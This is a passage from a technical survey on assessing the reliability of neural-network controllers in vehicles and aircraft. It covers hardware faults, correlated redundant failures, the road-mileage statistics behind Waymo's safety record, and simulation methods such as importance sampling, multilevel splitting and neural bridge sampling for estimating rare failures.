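*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports neutron-beam tests at laboratories in Britain and the United States. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per hour at sea level. One hour in the beam therefore equals about 110,000 years of natural exposure. A processor that made 100 errors in ten hours in the beam would have a natural error rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour.

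The experimenters observed fewer than one error per 1,000 executions of the program. Scaled to sea level, this gives an upper limit of about 10⁻¹² errors per execution, or 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for a network that runs ten times a second. The limit covers only errors caused by neutrons, and the natural rate was not measured. At an airliner's cruising altitude, neutrons are several hundred times as frequent, which raises the limit to roughly 10⁻⁵ per hour.

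An error rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is far above 10⁻⁹, but voting can mask the errors. Suppose three processors run the same network, and each corruption affects one execution on one processor. If each processor has that error rate, two would be wrong in the same execution only about 10⁻¹⁴ times per hour. Corruption that stays in memory is more dangerous, so the system also has to detect it and reload the weights.

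Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, try to make the network itself tolerate failures. They run each neuron on its own microcomputer and claim that a small network stays accurate if up to 15% of its neurons fail. During training, they switch neurons off at random so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Their argument covers only the average change in output and assumes that a failed neuron outputs zero. But a flipped bit can make a neuron output an enormous number, and one large error is more likely to cause a catastrophe than a small loss of average accuracy.

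### Copies and separately trained networks

Voting among copies of a network gives no protection when the network is wrong, because copies with the same weights and inputs all make the same mistake, as both of Ariane 5's inertial units did. If each copy misses a certain kind of obstacle once in 10,000 hours, so does the whole system.

Developers can make separately trained networks differ by varying the starting weights, the arrangement of neurons or the training examples. But if no training set contains an overturned lorry, all the networks may fail to recognise one, and if they all learn from the same labels, they may learn the same labelling mistakes. Valiaveedu therefore argues that risk analysis should treat AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming independence. Zhang and Li reviewed 83 papers published between 2011 and 2018 and found none that studied defences against common-cause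 failure.

For two networks that each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is

Pr(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. When p is small, ρ is close to the share of one network's failures in which the other fails too.

Independently written programs give an idea of realistic correlations. In the two N-version programming experiments, the voting results imply an average correlation of roughly 0.02 to 0.06 between the students' programs and 0.1 to 0.3 between those written by AI agents. Neural networks may be more or less correlated than these programs, but these figures give no reason to assume a correlation near zero.

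### Mobileye's two sensing channels

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, proposes separating the sensors as well as the software. One channel uses only cameras, and the other uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each channel builds its own complete model of the car's surroundings.

There are good physical reasons to expect the two channels to fail at different times. Cameras depend on contrast and lose detail in darkness or glare. Radar and lidar send out their own signals and measure distance directly, so they can detect a white lorry against a bright sky. If one channel tends to work better in the conditions where the other fails, their failures could be negatively correlated, and the channels would fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

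The design could also make testing much easier. Suppose each channel has a mean time between dangerous errors of 10,000 hours, so p is about 10⁻⁴ per hour. About 30,000 hours without an error would support this figure for one channel. If the channels are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁸. Showing this by testing the whole system would take 300 million hours. The table shows how the result changes with the correlation.

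| Correlation ρ | Chance that the second channel also fails when the first does | Probability that both fail in an hour | Hours without a joint failure needed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 150 million |
| 0.001 | 0.11% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 27 million |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures about 100 times as likely as they would be if failures were independent, so the car would have one every million hours on average instead of every 100 million.

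Difficult conditions can create a correlation between the failures of two channels that have nothing else in common. Suppose each channel fails with an average probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour, but with probability 0.005 per hour in heavy rain, which makes up 1% of driving hours. Even if the channels fail independently within each kind of weather, the probability that both fail in an hour is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. This is 25 times the figure for full independence, although the correlation is only 0.0024.

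To show directly that the failures of two channels are only weakly correlated, engineers would have to record failures of one channel and count how often the other failed too. With no joint failures among 300 failures of the first channel, they could be 95% confident that the second fails in at most 1% of such cases. At one failure per 10,000 hours, recording 300 takes three million hours, as long as it would take to show a joint failure rate of at most 10⁻⁶ per hour by testing the complete system. A thousand cars that each drive 3,000 hours a year could do this in a year. They would need 50 years to show that the correlation is at most 0.0001.

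Recorded driving makes part of this work easy, because a disagreement between the channels shows that one of them is wrong. But if both miss the same obstacle, they agree, and the recording shows no error. Finding such cases requires a third source of information, such as human reviewers, better sensors or a test track where engineers know the position of every object. Tests in rain, fog and low sun can find shared weaknesses much faster than ordinary driving. However, engineers can test only the conditions they have thought of, and they need to know how common those conditions are to turn the results into a probability per hour.

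Two perception channels can't protect equally against missed obstacles and false alarms. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it fails to brake only when both miss one, but it brakes for every false alarm from either. If each channel raised a dangerous false alarm once in 10,000 hours, the car would brake hard unnecessarily about once in 5,000 hours, which can cause a collision on a motorway. If the car brakes only when both channels agree, false alarms become rare, but a miss by either channel is enough to cause a crash.

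## Failure rates from road and flight experience, since 2016

Driverless cars now carry passengers in ordinary traffic, so engineers can estimate some failure rates of learned controllers by counting crashes. The reliability of these estimates depends mainly on how rare the type of crash is. US road crashes injure about 70 people for each one they kill, so evidence about injuries builds up much faster than evidence about deaths.

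### How many miles are enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. US traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If a car's true rate is p, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. As in any failure-free test, 95% confidence requires this probability to be 5% or less:

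(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Showing that they are 20% safer would take far longer, because the difference in deaths is small. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 10.9 deaths and the safer cars about 8.7, and chance alone often produces a difference of two.

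| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

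Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before cars go on sale.

### Adding what engineers already believe

Their calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road, for example that it has a simple emergency-stop system verified by conventional methods. Bayesian inference can include such knowledge, but when failures are this rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference* limits this problem by requiring only a few beliefs instead of a complete prior distribution.

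Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use two beliefs about a car's unknown fatality rate X per mile:

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ
Pr(X ≥ L) = 1

Here ε is the engineering goal, and θ is the confidence, before road testing, that the car meets it. L is the lowest plausible rate, which is above zero because a tyre can burst however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence that X is at most p.

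After n miles without a death, the worst prior has only two possible rates. It puts probability θ on ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence in the claim is then

c = θ exp(−εn) / [θ exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) exp(−pn)]

Solving for n gives the distance needed:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

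Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human fatality rate. If engineers start out 90% confident that the car meets this goal, 69 million miles without a death give them 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If they start out 50% confident, they need 273 million miles, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure. At 10%, they need 476 million.

The prior belief is therefore what reduces the evidence needed. Someone who is 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs little evidence to become 95% sure that it is at least as safe as they are, and someone who starts at 95% needs none. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this prior confidence, θ, on how many similar systems, verified in the same way, later proved free of dangerous faults. Such a history is hard to find for learned driving software.

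With θ = 0.9 and L = 10⁻¹⁵, a single death also raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The stated beliefs allow a car that meets the goal to be almost perfect and hardly ever kill anyone, so under the worst prior, a death is strong evidence that the car misses the goal.

The most conservative prior for one question can give over-optimistic answers to another. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) therefore derives separate results for the probability of future operation without failure. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) drop the assumption that each mile is independent of the last. With enough initial doubt about independence, more failure-free driving can eventually reduce confidence.

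In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that logs can make a monitor look safer than it is if they record its mistakes without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. This can happen even when the logs are used in a way meant to be cautious.

### Waymo's record

The largest public record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault and excludes freeways.

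| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | About 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of how many crashes it avoided, and the intervals treat each count as a Poisson variable. Waymo's vehicles had three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count, but even the upper end of its interval, about nine crashes, would be a reduction of 85%. The count could still rise, because Waymo leaves a crash's status as unknown until it obtains the police report.

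Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to compare death rates. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* lists three fatal collisions involving Waymos by late August 2026. In two of them, a human driver rear-ended an empty Waymo. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck an empty Waymo. According to Westword, the Waymo wasn't at fault in any of them.

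Waymo vehicles were in three fatal collisions over 271.3 million miles, or 1.1 per 100 million miles (95% interval 0.2 to 3.2). *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. The interval for Waymo therefore includes fatal collision rates well below the national death rate and rates more than twice as high. Excluding crashes that other people caused leaves zero deaths and an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles, but a fair comparison would then have to exclude the same kind of crash for human drivers.

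### Independent checks

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, but it doesn't require them to report mileage. Only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

In *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked Waymo's crash rate using federal reports for 2021 to 2024. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met this criterion, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag.

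Waymo had 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.1 for human drivers. Allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction is between roughly 60% and 76%. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The results for individual cities vary more. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, so they can both be right, but the measured benefit depends on which crashes the analyst counts. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but it had driven only 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would average about two crashes.

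*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company. A language model sorted the crash descriptions into standard types. The share of single-vehicle crashes was about a fifth to a half as large among driverless crashes as among human ones. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit by another vehicle about eight times as often as they hit one, while for human drivers the two were equally common. This method can't show whether automated cars crash more or less often overall.

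Jang also found that tow counts in the federal data can give a false impression of crash severity. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, and in 159 the other party's vehicle did. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if it has little damage.

Tesla's published crash figures come mostly from cars with a human driver supervising the software, so they measure the driver and the software together. Drivers also tend to use the software where driving is easy, which lowers its crash rate. Comparing Tesla with Waymo would require driverless mileage and crash counts for the same kinds of road.

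### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than human drivers is too low a standard, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

Excluding alcohol-related crashes from the human benchmark would raise the mileage needed to test automated vehicles against it. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes. If excluding them hardly changed the total miles driven, the human rate would fall to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and showing that automated vehicles match it would take 466 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

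Human drivers in newer cars are another possible benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims covering 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of newer cars. These reductions were only slightly smaller than those measured against all drivers.

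Some streets are more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights each part of a city in the human benchmark by how much its own cars drive there, but it can't yet adjust for time of day. Analysts have objected that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and the results may not hold elsewhere. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars missed signs for closed ramps and drove into construction zones, according to trend's *Alphabet-Tochter Waymo ruft fast 3.900 Robotaxis zurück*. The company temporarily restricted freeway trips while it changed the software.

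Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. IIHS counted only reported crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers.

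Automated cars sometimes drive with nobody inside who could be injured. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

Waymo's cars can also request help from a remote employee in unusual situations, which the company says has always been part of the design. Waymo's crash rate includes any effect of that help. It is therefore a fair measure of the service, but it doesn't separate the neural networks' contribution from that of the other software and human support.

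### Whether an update resets the count

Waymo combines miles from every version of its software. It argues that researchers commonly pool versions in studies of safety technologies, and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. It assesses each new release separately before deploying it.

Pooled data from successive software versions show how safely the service has performed so far. Using them to predict the current version's safety also requires a reason to think that the latest update did not make the software less safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) expresses doubt that older data can support a claim about new learned software, because nobody can explain well enough how the networks work.

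An update meant to fix a known fault may not work. In November 2025, Waymo finished updating its fleet to keep its cars from driving past stopped school buses, as some had done. NHTSA later opened an investigation into whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

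Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise between keeping all the old miles and discarding them. They add a belief φ, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence under the 90% prior. The new version then needs the following distance to support the same claim:

| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
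|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With only an 80% belief that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version requires more miles than the old one did, because the old version's requirement was based on a 90% belief that it met a very strict goal.

A reset matters more for measuring fatal crashes than for measuring serious ones. Waymo's fleet had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026), and it covered roughly 50 million more in the next three months. If a new version drove that far without a death, the 95% upper limit on its fatality rate would still be about five times the human rate. But human drivers would have about 11 serious crashes over that distance, so three months of driving could reveal a large rise or fall in the serious crash rate.

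### From near misses to deaths

Engineers would like to predict deaths from less severe events, which are more common. The simplest method is to assume a fixed ratio between the two. Among human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates, about 5.7% of injury crashes cause a serious injury or death. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been this severe, but only about three were. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The ratio overestimated serious crashes here, but it could underestimate them for a car that rarely has minor crashes and occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at high speed.

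*Extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, offers a way to extrapolate from near misses. For each close encounter, engineers measure the smallest time gap that separated the car from a collision. A gap of zero is a crash. If they look only at gaps below a low enough threshold, the amount y by which a gap falls below it follows approximately a known distribution:

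Pr(shortfall greater than y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ and the shape ξ come from fitting the formula to the near misses. Suppose a car has one gap shorter than a second every 1,000 miles, and the fit gives σ = 0.25 seconds. A crash is a gap of zero, which is a shortfall of one second.

| Shape ξ | Near misses with a gap under 0.75 seconds | Near misses that end in a crash | Crashes per million miles |
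|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 35% | 0.6% | 6 |
| −0.2 | 33% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

The two fits give nearly the same results for ordinary near misses, but their predicted crash rates differ by a factor of 19. At ξ = −0.25, the predicted crash rate is zero. The engineers therefore need data from a great many near misses to determine ξ precisely.

The method also assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same process as near misses. This is reasonable for a car that brakes slightly too late, because it will have many near misses before it hits something. But a car whose network fails to recognise an overturned lorry may drive straight into it without having any near misses first. Estimating deaths also requires estimating how severe the crashes will be.

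Disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the automated system, are also commonly counted in place of crashes. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable for safety claims. Drivers take over for many harmless reasons, so the total can fall while the rare dangerous cases remain.

### The gap to aviation

At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is

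1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × 25 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

This rate is about 270 times the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single catastrophic failure condition, and nearly three times the 10⁻⁷ per hour that regulators originally allowed for all of an aeroplane's systems together. A car that only just matches human drivers therefore falls far short of the standard for flight controls.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 11 million hours of driving at the same speed. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo's fleet would need about 375 years to drive the three billion failure-free hours that support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even with 90% initial confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹¹ per hour, conservative Bayesian inference requires about 755 million hours.

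Neural controllers have been used for far fewer hours in aircraft and spacecraft than in cars. Even a hundred of the InnoCube satellite's experiments would total less than 1/400,000 of Waymo's hours. Spacecraft rarely fly in large fleets, so engineers usually can't build up hours by running many copies at once. A lander makes only one landing per mission, and engineers would need about 300 successful landings in a row to show with 95% confidence that its controller fails in at most one landing in 100.

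## Estimating rare failures in simulation, since 2018

A lander touches down once per mission, but a simulator can land it thousands of times a day. Engineers draw the conditions of each run, such as wind, sensor noise and other traffic, at random from the assumed operational distribution and count the runs that end in a catastrophe. This is *plain Monte Carlo* simulation. If the true probability per run is p, the estimate from N runs has a typical relative error of

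√((1 − p) / (pN))

Estimating a failure probability p of 10⁻⁶ with an error of 10% takes about N = 10⁸ simulation runs, of which about a hundred end in failure. If each run takes a minute, one processor would need 190 years, or 190,000 years for p = 10⁻⁹. Researchers have therefore adapted older statistical methods that make failures common in the simulator and then correct the estimate for that change.

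### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, engineers draw the conditions from a *proposal distribution* G, which they choose so that many runs fail. Each failing run then counts only as much as its conditions are rarer in real use. If Q(x) is the probability of conditions x under the operational distribution, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/N) × sum of Q(x)/G(x) over the failing runs

The weight Q(x)/G(x) is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a landing fails whenever a gust from the left exceeds 4.75 standard deviations. If gusts follow a bell curve, the probability of failure is 10⁻⁶. Engineers can shift the centre of the curve to 4.75, so that about half the runs fail. A run with a gust right at the threshold then counts as only 0.000012 of a failure. Estimating the probability with an error of 10% takes about 540 runs instead of 100 million.

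A bad proposal distribution can make a wrong answer look precise. Suppose the same controller also fails when a gust from the right exceeds 4.5 standard deviations, which raises the true failure probability to 4.4 × 10⁻⁶. The shifted curve produces such a gust about once in 10²⁰ runs, so the engineers still get 10⁻⁶, and the spread of their weights indicates an error of only 10%. The method is correct on average only because a run with such a gust would have a weight above 10¹⁴.

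*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that importance sampling will probably return zero if failing inputs are hard to find. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator that guarantees a stated accuracy, at a stated confidence, from a finite number of runs. Such guarantees often rely on results like Hoeffding's inequality, which requires an upper bound on the weights. In the gust example, that bound would have to exceed 10¹⁴, and the guarantee would be too wide to use.

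### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. For a simulated car, engineers might score each run by its smallest distance to an obstacle. They simulate N runs from the operational distribution and find that the closest tenth came within 8 metres, so 8 metres becomes the first level. They discard the other runs and copy this tenth until they have N runs again.

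To vary the copies, the engineers change the conditions of each one slightly, for example by moving a pedestrian's starting point, and simulate it again. They reject any change that takes the car back outside 8 metres, and accept the rest with a probability that depends on how plausible the new conditions are. After enough changes, the copies are a new sample of the situations in which the car comes within 8 metres. If a tenth of those come within 5 metres, the next level is 5 metres. The engineers repeat the process until the level is zero.

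With six levels, each of which a tenth of the runs reach from the one before, the failure probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

If all runs are independent, each level contributes (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N) = 9/N to the squared relative error. Six levels contribute 54/N, so a relative error of 10% requires N = 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in all. In practice, copies resemble their parents, and each change made to reduce that resemblance requires another simulation. With ten changes per copy, the total is about 275,000 runs, about 360 times fewer than plain Monte Carlo needs.

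Splitting, like extrapolation from near misses, works badly when nothing leads up to the failure. If a network fails to recognise overturned lorries and none of the first N runs contains one, small changes to the surviving runs won't produce one. The estimated failure probability then omits those crashes, with no sign that they are missing.

Structural engineers use essentially the same method under the name *subset simulation*. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines it with importance sampling for systems that can fail in several separate ways. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods for automated driving, describes a version that learns from recorded traffic how often each situation occurs. Practitioners consulted for the review said they already use similar techniques, and named the large number of variables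 in a traffic scenario as a key limitation.

### Neural bridge sampling

Multilevel splitting treats a run that comes within 7.9 metres completely differently from one that stays 8.1 metres away. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace these hard levels with a gradual preference for worse runs. Let f(x) be the safety score of a run with conditions x, where the run fails if f(x) is at or below a threshold γ. Generation k of the simulation draws its conditions in proportion to

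ρₖ(x) = ρ₀(x) × exp(−βₖ × max(f(x) − γ, 0))

Here ρ₀ is the operational distribution. A failing run keeps its full weight, and a safe one loses weight according to how far it was from failing. At β = 0 this is ordinary driving or flying, and as β grows, the distribution approaches the failures alone. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Simulate N runs from the operational distribution.
2. Raise β as far as possible while the runs keep at least a set fraction of their total weight.
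3. Copy runs with high weight and drop those with low weight.
4. Move each copy by *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which uses the slope of the safety score to head for worse conditions that are still plausible.
5. Train a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that computes a reversible transformation, to turn the new generation into a standard bell curve. Successive generations then overlap more, which makes it easier to compare them.
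6. Estimate the ratio Eₖ between the total weights of the new generation and the previous one.
7. Repeat from step 2 until a large enough share of the runs fail.

Step 6 is the *bridge*, and it uses runs from both generations. Without the transformation, the formula is

Eₖ = [average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over generation k−1] / [average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over generation k]

The failure probability is the product of all these ratios and the share of the last generation that fails.

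Sinha and colleagues ran each method with the same number of simulations, 50,000 to 100,000, and repeated every test ten times. They calculated the true probabilities separately from up to 50 million plain simulations. The table gives typical relative errors, converted from their squared errors. The last column shows how many times more runs plain Monte Carlo would need to match neural bridge sampling.

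| Test system | Failure probability | Error, plain | Error, splitting | Error, neural bridge | Saving over plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with two variables | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% | 230 times |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% | 2.6 times |
| Rocket 1 landing | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% | 110 times |
| Rocket 2 landing | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% | 11 times |
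| Racing network A | About 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% | 5 times |
| Racing network B | About 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% | 8 times |

Other researchers had formally proved that the hill-climbing car's neural controller would succeed from every permitted starting position at zero speed. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof didn't cover, and the controller failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failures lay in an irregular region of starting conditions, where splitting did worse than plain simulation.

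The rockets used conventional controllers and had to land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad, in wind modelled with 100 random numbers. The safety target was a failure probability below 10⁻⁵. Plain simulation was enough to show that Rocket 2 did not meet this target, but only neural bridge sampling showed with confidence that Rocket 1 did not meet it either.

The two racing networks steered from images on randomly generated tracks. Their average scores were almost identical, 903 and 899, yet network A failed catastrophically two to three times as often as network B. Neural bridge sampling gave its smallest savings on the only neural controllers in the set, which were these two networks and the controller for the hill-climbing car. The racing figures leave out any systematic error, because the true failure probabilities were still uncertain after two million runs.

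Those two million runs, at up to a minute each, could take almost four years of processor time. Nobody could check an estimate near 10⁻⁹ this way, so the method's accuracy at aviation's target has to be extrapolated from its accuracy on much more common failures.

### Searching for failures

Engineers often want to find a failure before they estimate its probability. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the likeliest one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let a reinforcement learning program choose the disturbances in a simulation, such as another pilot's turns. The program's total reward is

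sum of log p(xₜ | sₜ) over all steps, plus R if the system fails, or minus d if it doesn't

Here p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of disturbance xₜ in situation sₜ, R is a fixed bonus, and d is the distance by which the run missed a failure. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the failure with the highest reward has the most likely sequence of disturbances. The search needs to control only the simulator's random numbers, so it can test software whose inner workings are hidden.

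Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The prototype tells airline pilots to climb or descend. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot took to respond, so the pilot told to climb was below the other aircraft by the time the climb began. Other near-collisions happened only when a pilot first manoeuvred against the advice, which pilots don't normally do.

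The search steered every encounter towards a collision, so the 18% is not a failure probability. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters. Knowing the exact probability of the most likely failure may not be enough to estimate the total probability of failure. If one failure sequence has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and 10,000 others have 10⁻¹⁰ each, the most likely one accounts for only 1% of the risk.

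The search is more useful for deciding what to fix. Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side to find encounters in which ACAS X failed and the older TCAS didn't. Developers could check a software update against its predecessor the same way. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward so that the search also favours severe failures.

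Some methods learn to provoke failures and still estimate their probability. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres around the vehicle under test. They kept only safety-critical moments in the training data and corrected the crash rate with importance weights. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

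*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving truck system. Earlier tests of such methods used simpler academic driving programs. The experimenters also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative network to produce failing scenarios. Both methods found failures where plain Monte Carlo found none. The experimenters then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in data with many variables, to identify the sensor noise common to the failures. To estimate a failure rate from such failures, engineers also need each one's likelihood ratio and a reason to believe that the search has found every important kind of failure.

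### Bounds from sampled trajectories

A simulated run can show how close a system came to failing, as well as whether it failed. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives each run a *robustness value*, the smallest margin by which it met its safety requirement. If the requirement is to avoid hitting a wall, a model car that gets no closer than one metre has a robustness value of 1. The paper uses the values from many runs to calculate an upper bound on a measure of risk, such as one based on the margin that only the worst 1% of runs fall below.

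A simple version of such a bound needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose a car makes 3,000 independent runs and never comes closer than 0.3 metres to a wall. By the same reasoning as for failure-free tests, engineers can be 95% confident that it comes closer than that in at most 0.1% of runs. Supporting a bound near 10⁻⁹ would take far too many runs.

The margin helps when engineers move from the simulator to a real vehicle. If the real car's path never differs from the simulated one by more than 0.1 metres, the car can get at most 0.1 metres closer to a wall than in simulation. It therefore stays at least 0.2 metres away in at least 99.9% of runs, with the same confidence. Cleaveland and colleagues prove similar bounds for a *nominal* system, which engineers can simulate, and a *perturbed* one with different noise. The perturbed system's risk exceeds the nominal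 system's by at most Δ, which depends on how far their trajectories can diverge.

The size of Δ depends heavily on whether the control loop corrects small deviations. Suppose the perturbation adds a millimetre of error at each step. If the loop shrinks existing deviations to 0.9 times their size at every step, the total never exceeds a centimetre. If engineers know only that deviations grow by at most a factor of 1.1 per step, the bound after 100 steps is about 138 metres, which is too large to be useful for a car in a corridor.

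For systems too complex for such a calculation, Cleaveland and colleagues estimate Δ from trajectories of both systems. They applied the method to neural controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car and for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. An estimate of Δ applies only to conditions like those in the recorded trajectories.

### Estimating risk from the network's weights

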